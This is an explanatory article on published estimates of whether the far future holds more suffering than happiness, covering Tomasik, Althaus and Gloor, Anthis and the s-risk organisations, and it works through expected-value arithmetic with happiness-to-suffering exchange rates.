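# Estimates that the future may contain more suffering than happiness

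## The claim and the people who make it

Since 2011 a small group of writers has argued that the future may contain more suffering than happiness if life from Earth spreads through space. Most of them write in or near effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time, and most think that preventing suffering matters more than creating happiness. Many others in the movement work to prevent human extinction because they expect the far future to be very good. If it is more likely to be bad, there is less reason to spend money on preventing extinction and more reason to spend it on improving the quality of the future.

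The argument covers three different claims, and people often slide from one to another.

1. Total suffering will grow.
2. The median future is net negative. Rank every possible future from worst to best, weight each by its probability, and the median future is the one in the middle. A future is net negative if it contains more disvalue than value.
3. The expected value of the future is negative. Expected value is the sum of the values of all possible futures, each multiplied by its probability.

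Suppose the world today contains 1 unit of suffering, and only two futures are possible.

| | Probability | Suffering | Happiness | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future A | 60% | 20 | 10 | −10 |
| Future B | 40% | 20 | 120 | +100 |

Suffering grows twentyfold in both futures, so the first claim is true. The second claim is also true, because future A is the worse of the two and has a 60% chance, which makes it the median future, and it is net negative. The third claim is false, because the expected value is 0.6 × (−10) + 0.4 × 100 = +34. The median can also be positive while the expected value is negative. For example, a 90% chance of +5 and a 10% chance of −100 give a median of +5 and an expected value of −5.5.

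Some of the main authors hold views that largely match the pattern in the table. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016), David Althaus and Lukas Gloor, two of the people who did most to start the field, judged that expected happiness exceeds expected suffering, plausibly by quite a bit, if extreme happiness and extreme suffering count equally. On that weighting, they reject the third claim. They added in a footnote that the median future is less likely to be positive, because most of the expected happiness comes from a few unlikely futures with vast amounts of it.

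The best-known number in the debate concerns only the first claim. In *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering*, Tomasik (2011) estimated about a 70% chance that space colonisation would cause more suffering than it reduces. He explicitly left out happiness, and granted in a footnote that colonisation would plausibly increase that too. He also compared colonisation with a future in which nobody from Earth colonises space, whereas the table compares the future with today. The 70% is therefore not an estimate of the chance that the future will be bad.

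### Welfare and the weight of suffering

In these estimates, welfare means the balance of good and bad experience, either in one life or added up over a population. Adding it up requires a common scale with happiness above a neutral point and suffering below it, and not everyone accepts that such a scale exists. Knutsson and Vinding think that a life can be flawed or flawless but never better than flawless, so nothing counts as positive welfare. On that view, any future that contains suffering is net negative, however much happiness is forecast. They call this idea controversial and add that their moral position does not depend on it.

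Most authors do count happiness as good, so they need an exchange rate, N, which is the number of units of happiness it takes to make up for one unit of suffering. The table used a rate of one, which is symmetric weighting. At a rate of ten, Future A comes to 10 − 200 = −190, Future B to 120 − 200 = −80, and the expected value drops from +34 to −146. The forecast is the same in both calculations, but the change in moral judgment makes the third claim true instead of false.

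The happiness-to-suffering ratio, E, depends on the forecast. It is expected future happiness divided by expected future suffering, which in the table is 54 divided by 20, or 2.7. Althaus and Gloor write that reducing the risk of extinction is good by your values only if E is greater than N. So two people can agree on every probability and still disagree about whether the future is worth having. They can also agree about its worth for different reasons, which is harder to notice.

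People who set N high usually hold suffering-focused moral views, which give reducing suffering priority over creating happiness. Knutsson and Vinding stress that views can be suffering-focused to different degrees. At one end is strong negative utilitarianism, the view that only minimising suffering matters. Weaker versions give happiness some weight, and others combine a duty to reduce suffering with rights that protect people's lives and autonomy. On lexical views, no amount of happiness makes up for certain kinds or degrees of suffering. A related position, called the Asymmetry, is that creating a miserable life is bad, while creating a happy one is at best neutral.

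### S-risks

Nick Bostrom defined an existential risk in 2002 as one that would wipe out Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. Tomasik's successors Althaus and Gloor objected that this puts extinction and vast suffering in one category, though many people would think vast suffering far worse. To describe the outcomes that worried them most, they defined suffering risks, or s-risks, as risks of events that bring about suffering in cosmically significant amounts, where "significant" means relative to the suffering we should expect in the future anyway.

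In their own illustration, an event adds 10^25 unhappy individuals to a future with 10^35 happy ones. The event is an s-risk because 10^25 miserable beings is an appalling number. But it is not an existential risk, and if happiness and suffering are weighted equally, it barely changes the total, since there are ten billion happy beings for each unhappy one. Someone could therefore think s-risks quite probable and still reject both the second and the third claim. In *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks*, DiGiovanni concedes that the worst s-risks seem much less likely than human extinction, which gives people who expect a very good future a reason to rank them lower. He argues for working on them because few people do, because the worst outcomes may be easier to prevent than the best ones are to bring about, and because many moral views would welcome the result.

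### Why space settlement dominates the totals

The writers discussed here all focus mostly on futures in which life leaves Earth, because those futures could contain far more minds. Earth intercepts about one part in two billion of the Sun's output. (Its disc is about 6,400 km in radius, and the sunlight that reaches it has spread over a sphere 150 million km in radius.) A civilisation that collected a thousandth of the Sun's output would have roughly two million times the energy that falls on Earth. Tomasik argues that much of this energy would go into computation. If some of that computation amounts to digital minds, meaning computer processes that have experiences, they could outnumber all the minds biology has produced by many orders of magnitude. Philosophers dispute whether digital minds are possible.

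The number of suitable planets limits how much biological life there could be. DiGiovanni cites an estimate that the Milky Way holds potentially billions of planets capable of sustaining life, though the estimate doesn't cover how many have life now. If settlers put animals on even a small share of those planets, Earth's animals would be a tiny fraction of the total.

This makes a fairly strong case for the first claim. If the number of minds goes up a millionfold, the average suffering per mind has to fall by more than a factor of a million for the total to shrink. Tomasik acknowledges that this could happen if the density of suffering were exceedingly low. DiGiovanni lists reasons to think that severe suffering could mostly disappear by default, including long-run gains in human health, the prospect of cultivated meat, and the possibility that designers will make digital minds happy. He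 also gives factory farming as a precedent that points the other way. People killed at least 10 billion land animals a year for meat in 1970 and about 70 billion by 2020, while human lives plausibly got better.

The numbers don't support the other two claims. A larger population means more happiness as well as more suffering, and it makes a good future better and a bad one worse.

### Who has made the argument

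Brian Tomasik began publishing essays on utilitarianism on his website in June 2006 and renamed the collection *Essays on Reducing Suffering* in 2008. He wrote the colonisation essay in December 2011, after a question from Rob Wiblin, and kept revising it until 2019. Because he thinks someone will colonise space regardless, he advises those who fear the result to bargain with those who want it, dropping their opposition in return for safeguards against suffering. He says he resisted this idea at first and credits Carl Shulman with persuading him.

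According to Timelines' *Timeline of Foundational Research Institute*, Tomasik ran a Facebook poll on 11 July 2013 to name a new group that would study future suffering, the Foundational Research Institute began work that month, and he left his job at Microsoft in October to do research. The institute published Althaus and Gloor's paper in September 2016. Max Daniel presented s-risks to a wider audience at an effective altruism conference in Boston in June 2017.

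In March 2020 the institute renamed itself the Center on Long-Term Risk. In its announcement, the Center on Long-Term Risk (2020) explained that staff had come to find the old name "confusing and grandiose", and that they kept "suffering" out of the new one because academics tended to associate the word with direct charity and activism. The group had moved to London by then. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *About us*, it became an independent British charity at the end of 2021 and now aims to address worst-case risks from advanced AI.

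The Center on Long-Term Risk's current research does not directly address Tomasik's question. Its *Summer Update 2026* (2026) describes two programmes. One studies how language models acquire personality traits, with a new focus on malevolent ones. The other studies "safe Pareto improvements", which are changes to the way agents bargain that leave no party worse off. Neither aims to estimate whether the future is good or bad on balance, though one of the eight summer fellows is working on the broader strategy of reducing s-risks. In *Leadership change at the Center on Long-Term Risk*, a departing leader who had worked on s-risks for six years wrote that they no longer expected to reduce them in the way they had hoped. This was partly because of cluelessness, the problem that we may be unable to tell whether the distant effects of our actions are good or bad.

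The second organisation is the Center for Reducing Suffering, which Magnus Vinding and Tobias Baumann founded in 2020. Vinding, who trained as a mathematician, wrote *Suffering-Focused Ethics* (2020), the fullest statement of the moral view. Baumann, a former quantitative trader, wrote *Avoiding the Worst* (2022), an introduction to s-risks. The centre's *Team* page lists Tomasik as an adviser. Vinding writes in *About* that he left in 2026 to do independent research. The centre has about three full-time staff, and late in 2026 it was trying to raise $100,000 to hire one or two researchers on the governance of AI or space. It has stayed closer to the original subject. Its *Essay contest*, for example, is about space expansion and future suffering.

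Jacy Reese Anthis of the Sentience Institute came to the question from a different background. The institute studies moral circle expansion, the process by which societies extend moral concern to beings they used to ignore, and has worked a good deal on farmed animals. Anthis has published his own assessment of the reasons for and against expecting a good future. The groups know each other's work (Baumann was a guest on the institute's podcast in 2021), so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they had reached it independently.

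### Where the suffering would come from

Writers on the subject propose several sources of future suffering. Animal farming could continue and spread, as it did when people grew richer in the twentieth century. Settlers could carry wildlife to other planets, where most of the animals born would die young and in pain. Animals may already be living on distant planets, and a civilisation able to help them might decide to leave them alone. Human or artificial researchers could run sentient simulations, which are detailed enough that the creatures in them have experiences. Large computer systems could contain suffering subroutines, components that suffer while doing useful work.

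Other proposals involve intent. Rival powers could threaten to create suffering to extort concessions, and sometimes carry out the threat. A sadistic or vengeful ruler could use advanced technology to punish people on a scale that no past tyrant could reach. An AI system trained to care about suffering could, through a small error, produce it instead.

Tomasik's last category, black swans, covers possibilities nobody has thought of yet, and he finds it plausible that something in it will outweigh everything else on the list.

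## The published estimates and what each one measures

Only a few people have put a figure on any part of this argument. They answered different questions, so you can't average their figures or tally them for and against a good future.

### Tomasik's 70%

Tomasik arrived at his 70% estimate by going through the ways colonisation could reduce suffering and looking for opposing effects. For most, he found one at least as strong. Colonists might rescue suffering animals on other planets, but they might also carry animals to planets that have none. He did not calculate the 70% from this list. The other 30% or so covers futures in which technology prevents more suffering than it causes.

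He gives nearly the same number, 72%, in *Summary of My Beliefs and Values on Big Questions*, which lists his probabilities for 36 propositions on topics from free will to climate change. He warns there that most of the numbers are quick guesses, made by picking a probability that feels right. The 70% and the 72% are best treated as a single opinion.

A probability also doesn't measure the size of the change, and Tomasik's reasons suggest that suffering could increase by much more than it could decrease. Colonists can only prevent suffering that would otherwise exist, but they could run far more minds than there were ever animals to rescue. Tomasik therefore expects total suffering to rise even if every planet within reach held suffering animals and the colonists were committed to helping them. One of his main reasons for doubt is that aliens might colonise the same region if we don't, and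 might cause more suffering than we would.

### The same question with happiness included

Tomasik originally asked whether colonisation would "cause net suffering", a phrase that misled at least one careful reader. Pablo Stafforini, a classical utilitarian who gives happiness and suffering equal weight, answered Tomasik's list of questions himself. He took "net suffering" to mean suffering minus happiness and gave a probability of 1%. He added that if Tomasik only meant that there would be more suffering than before colonisation, his answer was 99%. Stafforini has since disowned both numbers, but they show how much an estimate can depend on how readers interpret the question. Tomasik reworded the question and now explains that causing 1 unit of suffering while preventing 4 others counts as preventing 3 units of net suffering, whatever the effect on happiness.

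Tomasik has also answered the question that Stafforini thought he was asking. Weighing happiness and suffering as a typical classical utilitarian would, he put the chance that human-inspired colonisation would create more suffering than happiness at slightly under 50%. He thought the default should be about 50%, because it is unclear whether a random collection of minds would contain more suffering or more happiness. A fairly equal society could produce a large surplus of happiness even if everyone in it were selfish. But a powerful few have often ruled a powerless many, and the future could also contain a large neglected class like today's animals. He added that the expected value might depend on a few unlikely futures that are extremely good or extremely bad, and that the extremely good ones were plausibly more likely.

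When Tomasik gives happiness and suffering equal weight, he is close to undecided about the median future and leans towards a positive expected value. People tend to use his 70% to support a very different conclusion.

Tomasik leaves happiness out of his main estimate for moral reasons. He describes his values as a parliament of moral views. He gives 90% of the non-selfish seats to a negative utilitarianism focused on extreme suffering, and 10% to everything else people care about, including happiness, love and knowledge. He leans towards the view that no amount of pleasure can outweigh the worst pains, such as being disembowelled by a predator while conscious.

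### Why he would rather bargain

Tomasik argues for bargaining with colonisation's supporters on strategic grounds. He thinks only extreme measures could stop the technology, and that the people who keep developing it will end up with most of the world's power. Opponents would therefore have very little chance of winning outright, and a deal gives them a better chance of getting part of what they want.

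To use made-up numbers, a 1% chance of preventing all future suffering prevents 1% of it in expectation, while a 50% chance of persuading colonists to cut it by a tenth prevents 5%. A deal with the colonists also helps if Tomasik is wrong about colonisation, because its critics would then avoid blocking something that reduces suffering.

Tomasik compares the situation to a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by cheating in any single round but both do better if they keep cooperating. In the political scientist Robert Axelrod's tournaments of this game, the most successful strategies never cheated first. Tomasik concludes that people who want to reduce suffering shouldn't attack first, though they should be ready to withdraw cooperation for a while if the other side makes no concessions. For example, the two camps could cancel donations that work against each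 other and give the money to a project they both like. He also worries that a few violent activists could discredit the whole cause and make "suffering reducer" an insult.

The colonists' reason for agreeing is less clear. If they are going to win anyway, they have little reason to make concessions in exchange for their opponents' cooperation. Tomasik can reply that the requests are fairly easy to meet (don't spread wildlife, don't build simulations or subroutines that suffer) and that most people already dislike suffering. That may be enough, but the deal would then depend more on goodwill than on bargaining power. The comparison with a repeated game also gets weaker over time, because a group that has settled a galaxy may no longer need anything from the people who objected.

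Tomasik is fairly confident in his forecast about colonisation but much less sure whether particular efforts reduce suffering. He gives a 58% probability that the Foundational Research Institute, which he helped to start, reduces far-future suffering on balance. He gives 53% for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies how to keep advanced AI under control, and 50% for the effective altruism movement as a whole. He says he might not go above 60 or 65% even if that movement cared only about suffering, because long-run effects are so hard to predict.

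### Above one, but nowhere near a million

Althaus and Gloor put the ratio of happiness to suffering above one when the two are weighted symmetrically, but they give no specific figure. Prominent effective altruists privately gave them an estimate of 1,000,000 to 1. In their Center on Long-Term Risk paper, Althaus and Gloor call this far too high and add that a ratio is meaningless without a stated exchange rate between happiness and suffering.

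They object mainly that nobody understands the far future well enough to be so sure. If you allow for the chance that your whole picture is wrong, your estimate should move towards a more even balance, and it would take an enormous amount of evidence to justify a million to one. The arithmetic supports them. Suppose you are 99% sure of a future with a million units of happiness for every unit of suffering, and you give the remaining 1% to a future of the same size that is half happiness and half suffering. Out of a million units, expected happiness is then about 995,000 and expected suffering about 5,000, so the ratio is about 200 to 1. To keep it anywhere near a million to one, you would have to put the chance of the evenly mixed future at about one in a million or less.

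This works well against extreme optimism, but it can't show that the ratio is below one. A ratio of 200 would still make the future overwhelmingly good if happiness and suffering count equally, and good in the view of anyone who thinks fewer than 200 units of happiness make up for one of suffering. Doubt about one's own picture would also require someone who was 99% sure of a terrible future to move towards the middle.

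Althaus and Gloor suspect that psychology explains some of the optimism about the future. People overestimate the chance of good events and tend to believe what they hope for, and thinking about future horrors is depressing, so fewer people do it. People also reliably underestimate the chance that at least one of many unlikely events will happen. Each route to vast suffering may be improbable, but the chance that at least one occurs can be fairly high. The same is true of routes to vast happiness, so this is a better argument for paying attention to s-risks than for any particular ratio of suffering to happiness.

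Althaus and Gloor compare reducing the risk of extinction to buying more tickets in a lottery over possible futures, a few wonderful and some terrible. They advise people who care especially about suffering to work on making the terrible tickets rarer. For AI, that means research aimed at preventing the worst failures, which they think may be easier than getting everything right. Like Tomasik, they want people with this priority to cooperate with those who work on survival.

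### Anthis's scoring exercise

In *The Future Might Not Be So Great* (2022), Anthis tried to estimate the expected value of the future directly, using 23 arguments about human survival and expansion into space. Six of the arguments, such as the long record of human progress, favour a positive expected value, six, such as humanity's treatment of animals, favour a negative one, and eleven could go either way. He scored each argument by how strongly it counts as evidence, with positive scores for a good future and negative scores for a bad one, and combined the scores.

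Adding the scores, the simplest way to combine them, gave −7. He also tried a scale on which each extra point doubles an argument's weight, because he thinks arguments about effective altruism often differ by large factors. On that scale, a score of 1 counts as 2 and a score of 10 counts as 1,024. The average was −410, so most of the heaviest scores were negative.

The choice of scale can matter more than the scores. If three arguments score +3 each and one scores −8, the simple sum is +1, but the total on the doubling scale is 8 + 8 + 8 − 256, or −232. Anthis acknowledges that dividing the arguments differently could also change the doubling-scale total, though not his simple sum. For example, a single argument with a score of −10 counts as −1,024 on the doubling scale, but if it is split into two arguments of −5 each, they count as −64 together.

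Anthis combined his own scores and other people's in various ways, and reports that the total came out highly negative around 30% of the time, weakly negative 40% and weakly positive 30%. It was almost never highly positive. These percentages are shares of the scoring methods he tried, so they don't imply a 70% chance that the future will be bad. Trying more versions of the doubling scale might well have raised the "highly negative" share without adding any evidence about the future. The totals measure the strength of evidence, not amounts of happiness or suffering, and Anthis presents them that way. He asks readers to take all such estimates "with golf balls of salt".

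Anthis weighs one unit of suffering equally with one unit of happiness, and treats creating a happy person as being as good as making an existing person happier by the same amount. But he includes opposing moral views in the table as arguments to score. Someone who thinks that preventing suffering always comes first could give that argument a score large enough to outweigh the other 22 combined.

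His stated conclusion is more cautious than most of his totals. He says the expected value of human expansion is "not highly positive", which leaves room for a slightly good future. He thinks this is enough to change priorities, because preventing extinction competes with other good uses of the same money. He also thinks an estimate this uncertain should sometimes count as zero when it is close to zero. He would shift resources towards what he calls quality risks, meaning risks to how good future lives will be rather than how many there are. His list of promising work includes moral circle expansion, research on digital minds, the study of cooperation, and some kinds of AI safety.

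Anthis acknowledges that most of the evidence here is his own intuition. He would like 5 to 30 people to read the arguments and give their own ranges. Longtermists think the far future should guide what we do now, and he guesses that over 90% of those he has raised the subject with had never considered it. He suspects they are biased towards optimism, but grants that a group in which pessimism is fashionable could be biased the other way.

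### Verdicts without a number

Many people have expected a good future without estimating how good. Anthis quotes Nick Beckstead, whose 2013 dissertation helped found longtermism. Beckstead thought the expected value of the future was positive, partly because human well-being had been rising for centuries, but he called the question open and asked for stronger arguments on either side.

Jan Brauner and Friederike Grosse-Holz treated the question at much greater length in *The Expected Value of Extinction Risk Reduction Is Positive* (2018). They estimated the value of preventing extinction, which can differ from the value of the future because another species, aliens or an uncontrolled AI might colonise space if humans disappeared. If human colonisation were worth −5 and the alternative −8, preventing extinction would be worth +3, even though the future it protects is bad. If the alternative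 were an empty universe, preventing extinction would be worth −5. Anthis thinks they missed many of the relevant arguments, and DiGiovanni published a rebuttal in 2021.

More recent work has moved away from whether the future is good or bad overall. MacAskill and Assadi (2026), in *Against Maxipok*, criticise Bostrom's rule that people who want to do the most good should maximise the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe. The rule makes most sense if nearly every possible future is either close to the best one or close to worthless, which they think is wrong. For example, if defending territory in space is easier than attacking it, groups with different values could divide the resources between them, and the result could fall anywhere between those extremes. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* concludes that many other projects can do as much good as reducing existential risk, even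 for people who think the far future matters most. This supports much of what Anthis recommends and doesn't depend on his pessimism, since someone who expects a very good future can still spend money on making it better.

The estimates that come with a figure, or at least a bound, compare as follows.

| Author | What the estimate measures | Answer | Method | Suffering against happiness | Advice |
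|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomasik | Chance that colonisation causes more suffering than it prevents | 70–72% | Intuitive judgment | Happiness left out | Bargain with supporters of colonisation |
| Tomasik, with happiness included | Chance that colonisation creates more suffering than happiness | Slightly under 50% | Intuitive judgment | Equal | As above |
| Althaus and Gloor, Center on Long-Term Risk | Expected happiness divided by expected suffering | Above 1, far below 1,000,000 | General argument | Equal | Reduce s-risks and cooperate with people working on survival |
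| Anthis | Expected value of human expansion | Not highly positive; 70% of scoring methods gave a negative total | Scores for 23 arguments | Equal | Work on the quality of the future before its size |

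## How probabilities, amounts and weights combine into one estimate

Each of these estimates covers one part of a larger sum. The whole sum is the expected value of the future, with N setting how heavily suffering counts:

expected value = Σ p × (H − N × S)

Here p is the probability of a future, H is its happiness, S is its suffering, and Σ means "add up over all futures". N is the same in every future, so you can add up happiness and suffering separately and bring in N at the end:

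expected value = expected happiness − N × expected suffering

The expected value of the future is positive when expected happiness is greater than N times expected suffering, where N is the weight given to suffering relative to happiness. Dividing both sides by expected suffering gives Althaus and Gloor's rule, E > N, where E is the ratio of expected happiness to expected suffering. Because E is calculated only from averages, you can't use it to work out whether the median future is good.

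Althaus (2018), in *Descriptive Population Ethics and Its Relevance for Cause Prioritization*, introduced N and E as a pair. The summary describes N as a goods-to-bads ratio and E as a bads-to-goods ratio, but the body reverses them, and his examples fit the body. Someone with an N of 100:1 thinks reducing bads is a hundred times as important as increasing goods, and someone with an E of 1000:1 expects a thousand times as much good as bad.

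Althaus writes "goods" and "bads" because most people care about more than happiness and suffering, including things like love, knowledge and injustice, so E depends partly on values. He imagines a hedonistic utilitarian, who cares only about pleasure and suffering, and an AI that wants many paperclips and few spam emails. Both have an N of 1:1. They could agree on every fact about the future, including that it will hold a thousand times as much pleasure as suffering and ten times as many spam emails as paperclips, but the utilitarian's E would be 1000:1 and the AI's would be 1:10.

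E and N must be measured in the same units. If you halve the unit of happiness, every amount of happiness doubles, and so does E. But N also doubles, because it takes twice as many of the smaller units to make up for the same suffering, so the comparison comes out the same. An E of 1,000 is good news only if N is below 1,000.

A single N may also not be enough. Althaus describes a woman, Anna, who would want many years of flourishing life in return for a minute of torture, but would accept a week of depression for one good hour. To fit her views into the formula, you would have to split suffering into types and give each its own N.

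### Four futures

The numbers in this example are only for illustration.

| Future | Probability | Happiness | Suffering | Balance at N = 1 | Balance at N = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utopia | 1% | 10,000 | 10 | +9,990 | +9,980 |
| Mixed | 59% | 10 | 20 | −10 | −30 |
| Empty | 30% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Very bad | 10% | 1 | 500 | −499 | −999 |

Expected happiness is 100 from the utopia, 5.9 from the mixed future and 0.1 from the very bad one, or 106 in total. Expected suffering from the same three futures is 0.1, 11.8 and 50, or 61.9 in total. E is therefore 106 divided by 61.9, about 1.7.

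At N = 1, the expected value is 106 − 61.9 = +44.1, even though 69% of the probability is on net-negative futures and the median future, the mixed one, has a value of −10. Doubling the weight on suffering to N = 2, a mild view in this debate, lowers the expected value to 106 − 123.8 = −17.8.

Such a small change in N flips the sign only because E is close to N. If the utopia held a million units of happiness, E would be about 160, and people with an N of 1, 2 or 100 would all call the future good.

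The mixed future is the most likely, with a 59% chance, but it has little effect on the result because it supplies only about 6% of expected happiness and 19% of expected suffering. The utopia supplies the other 94% of the happiness, and the very bad future supplies the other 81% of the suffering. Moving half of the utopia's 1% chance to the empty future lowers the expected value at N = 1 from +44.1 to about −5.9. Doubling the chance of the very bad future at the expense of the empty one lowers it to −5.8. Nobody can forecast the distant future well enough to tell a 1% chance of utopia from a 0.5% chance, and some decision theorists would discount a chance that small anyway.

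In the same example, cutting the chance of the empty future by one percentage point and spreading that point over the other three in proportion to their probabilities adds 0.63 to the expected value at N = 1 and subtracts 0.25 at N = 2. Moving one point from the very bad future to the empty one adds about 5 at N = 1 and about 10 at N = 2. Someone who is unsure about N can therefore be more confident that preventing the very bad future is good than that preventing extinction is. But moving a point from the empty future to the utopia adds about 100 at either value of N. Althaus similarly says in a footnote that even people with a high E and a low N may do better to make the very best futures more likely than to reduce extinction risk.

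Some people who worry most about suffering accept a forecast like this one. In *AMA*, an online question-and-answer session with Tobias Baumann, one reply says that most suffering-focused effective altruists the writer knows agree about the facts. They expect a small chance of a vast payoff to dominate the expected value on many moral views. Another reply says people may put s-risks first because they have a high N or a low E, and its writer guesses that N is the bigger source of disagreement. Given that writer's own forecast and the values of someone like the philosopher William MacAskill, s-risks would probably not be a top priority.

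### Where the large amounts come from

A real estimate has to calculate a figure like the utopia's 10,000 from several factors. In *The expected value of the long-term future*, Sittler (2018) takes each period, such as a century, and multiplies the probability that civilisation survives that long by the expected number of beings and the average value of their lives. He then adds up the results for all periods. N is not a separate factor here because the average value of a life already includes it.

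A very long future is likely only if the risk of extinction is very low. At a constant risk of 1% per century, civilisation lasts 99 more centuries on average, and half of that expected time falls within the next 69. Even at one in a million per century, the chance of lasting a billion years is only about 1 in 22,000. A very long utopia can dominate the sum only if the risk drops sharply at some point. Sittler suggests two ways this could happen, either of which would also protect a terrible civilisation: people might survive the invention of every possible dangerous technology, or they might settle so many distant places that no single disaster could reach them all.

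Sittler's formula also assumes that the number of beings and the quality of their lives are independent. Suppose two futures are equally likely, one with 1 being whose life is worth −1 and one with 100 beings whose lives are worth +1 each. The average population is 50.5 and the average quality is 0, so multiplying the averages gives 0. The correct expected value is half of −1 plus half of +100, or +49.5. If the single life is worth +1 and the 100 lives are worth −1 each, it is −49.5. Sittler thinks advanced technology would produce both large populations and good lives, provided most beings have access to it. A civilisation that ran on the labour of a huge powerless class could instead have a large population with bad lives.

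### How much the worst futures matter

Baumann (2021), in *Is most expected suffering due to worst-case outcomes?*, proposes ranking futures by how much suffering they contain and working out what share of all expected suffering comes from the worst 1%, 5% or 10%. He suggests that the worst cases dominate if, say, the worst 1% account for more than half of it, or the worst 5% for more than 80%.

The four-future example passes neither test. The worst 1% of outcomes account for about 8% of expected suffering, and the worst 5% account for about 40%. Happiness is much more concentrated, with 94% of expected happiness in the best 1% of outcomes. This pattern depends on the example's numbers, and a forecast with a tiny chance of immense suffering would reverse it.

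Baumann guesses that future suffering is the product of many independent factors, such as how much conflict there is and which values are powerful. Such products tend to follow a lognormal distribution, in which most outcomes are modest and a few are enormous. The spread of the distribution depends on a parameter, σ, that nobody knows how to estimate. The worst 1% of futures account for about 9% of expected suffering if σ is 1, 37% if it is 2, and 75% if it is 3.

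He looks for hints in other fields. War deaths seem to be concentrated in a few terrible wars, and people often model natural disasters the same way, but it isn't obvious that the worst crimes do most of the total harm from crime. He concludes that a large part of the effort to reduce suffering should go to worst cases and the rest to less extreme futures. This conclusion applies to forecasts that average over big unknowns such as the size of the universe. He thinks the extremes would be more likely to dominate if you could see how things actually turned out.

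An expected value can be undefined when extreme outcomes are probable enough. *The unexpected value of the future* (Wilkinson 2022) describes a future in which humanity spreads into isolated settlements, each of which founds new settlements or dies out independently of the others. The average settlement may be good or bad. In the simplest version, the probability of a total value around v shrinks in proportion to 1/v^1.5. Multiplying by v gives a contribution to expected value proportional to 1/√v. The sum of these contributions up to a limit V grows in proportion to √V, so it has no ceiling. The good futures add up to infinity and the bad ones to minus infinity, which leaves the expected value undefined even though each individual future has a finite value.

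Wilkinson grants that endless growth may be physically impossible, but argues that we don't know this, and that any nonzero probability of endless growth makes the expected value undefined. He proposes an extension of expected value theory that can still compare actions. A simpler response is to set a maximum on how good or bad the future can be, but the estimate then depends on where you set it. Even if good and bad futures are equally likely at every size, a limit on good futures that is 100 times higher than the limit on bad ones makes expected gains ten times as large as expected losses.

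### Many unlikely routes

Althaus and Gloor argue that many unlikely routes to vast suffering add up. Their argument works if the routes are independent. Ten such routes with a 5% chance each give a 40% chance that at least one occurs (1 − 0.95^10).

But the routes may depend on the same condition. Suppose all ten can occur only if digital minds are possible, that there is a 10% chance they are, and that each route then has an independent 50% chance. Each route still has a 5% chance overall, but the chance of at least one is now just under 10%.

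Whether the routes are independent or share a cause greatly affects the probability of an s-risk, but it doesn't change expected suffering. If each of ten routes has a 5% chance of happening and would produce 100 units of suffering, and the amounts add up, expected suffering is 10 × 5% × 100 = 50 in both cases. When the routes share a cause, vast suffering is rarer but much worse when it happens. A long list of routes should therefore raise your estimate of expected suffering only if you had left some of them out, and the increase depends on how much suffering each would involve.

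The list can also overestimate the risk. *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*, a blog post on forecasting, warns that most stories about disasters are far too specific to be probable. If each of the ten routes has a 0.1% chance instead of 5%, the chance of at least one is about 1%. Broad categories such as "animal farming spreads" are less prone to this problem than detailed scenarios about a particular war or machine. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *On fat-tailed distributions and s-risks* adds that even if a few catastrophes are far worse than the rest, a few sources don't necessarily account for most expected suffering.

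Happiness could also arise in many unlikely ways. Althaus and Gloor acknowledge in a footnote that a large computation could contain happy subroutines as easily as suffering ones. But they argue that most people's idea of a good life is complicated, so an indifferent process is more likely to produce something people would call bad than something they would value highly. For example, few people would care much about an isolated mind that felt intense joy for a few seconds and then vanished.

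Their reply works for people who want more from life than pleasure. But for a classical utilitarian, those few seconds of joy count as much as equally intense pain of the same length, so the asymmetry disappears. Deliberate effort is also an important source of happiness, because most people want it and will try to create it. Althaus and Gloor agree that civilisations that care about both happiness and suffering could create more happiness than the suffering anyone could expect to prevent.

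### Doubt about the model

Althaus and Gloor's other argument, from doubt about one's whole picture of the future, gets stronger as the doubt grows. If an optimist expects a million times more happiness than suffering, a 1% chance of an evenly mixed future cuts that ratio to about 200 to 1, a 10% chance to 19 to 1, and a 50% chance to 3 to 1. For a pessimist who starts at one to a million, the 10% and 50% chances would raise the ratio to 1 to 19 and 1 to 3.

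Doubt of this kind can't take a ratio below one, but it can still change whether the future counts as good for people with a high N. For someone with an N of 10, the future is good at a ratio of 19 and bad at a ratio of 3. Uncertainty about the facts therefore supports the case for a bad future only when combined with a moral view that gives suffering extra weight.

All these figures are based on an alternative future the same size as the expected one. If there is instead a 1% chance of an evenly mixed future that is a hundred times larger, the million-to-one ratio falls to about 3 to 1. If that larger future has a thousand units of happiness for each unit of suffering, the ratio is about 2,000 to 1. The ratio depends mostly on the largest future you take seriously, even if you think it unlikely. Baumann finds the overall effect of this kind of uncertainty unclear, because it allows for bets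 on very unlikely disasters but could also reduce the differences between futures.

Other people's forecasts are a further reason to moderate an extreme ratio. Althaus says that if your E is unusually high or low, you may be biased or may have paid too little attention to what others think. He is less sure that you should move your N towards theirs, because N expresses a moral view.

When someone doubts their own forecast, their estimate depends heavily on the ratio of happiness to suffering they assume by default. Assuming equal amounts is also a guess. Althaus and Gloor appeal to the record of happiness and suffering so far, which they think makes very high ratios especially doubtful. If most lives up to now have been good, a default ratio above one would be reasonable, and if most have been bad, it should be lower.

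## Humans and farmed animals today

Estimates of the future ratio of happiness to suffering naturally start from the record so far, and the data are best for the present. Over the past two centuries human lives have become longer, healthier and richer. People have also built a farming industry that keeps hundreds of billions of animals alive at any one time, mostly in bad conditions. In a 2023 post on the effective altruism movement's online forum, Kyle Fish tried to add human and animal welfare together and tentatively concluded that the total may be negative and falling.

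### Fish's calculation

Fish covered humans and the most common farmed animals from 1961 to 2021, the years with the most reliable data. For each species in each year he multiplied three numbers:

total welfare = population × welfare range × average position

Population here means the number of animals alive at one time. It is much smaller than the number killed in a year, because a chicken on an intensive meat farm lives only 40 to 50 days. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization publishes numbers for land animals but only total weights for farmed fish and shrimp, so Fish had to convert those weights into numbers of animals.

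The welfare range is the distance between the best and worst states a species can experience, on a scale where the human range is 1. Most of Fish's ranges came from Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that had just finished a long project on the subject.

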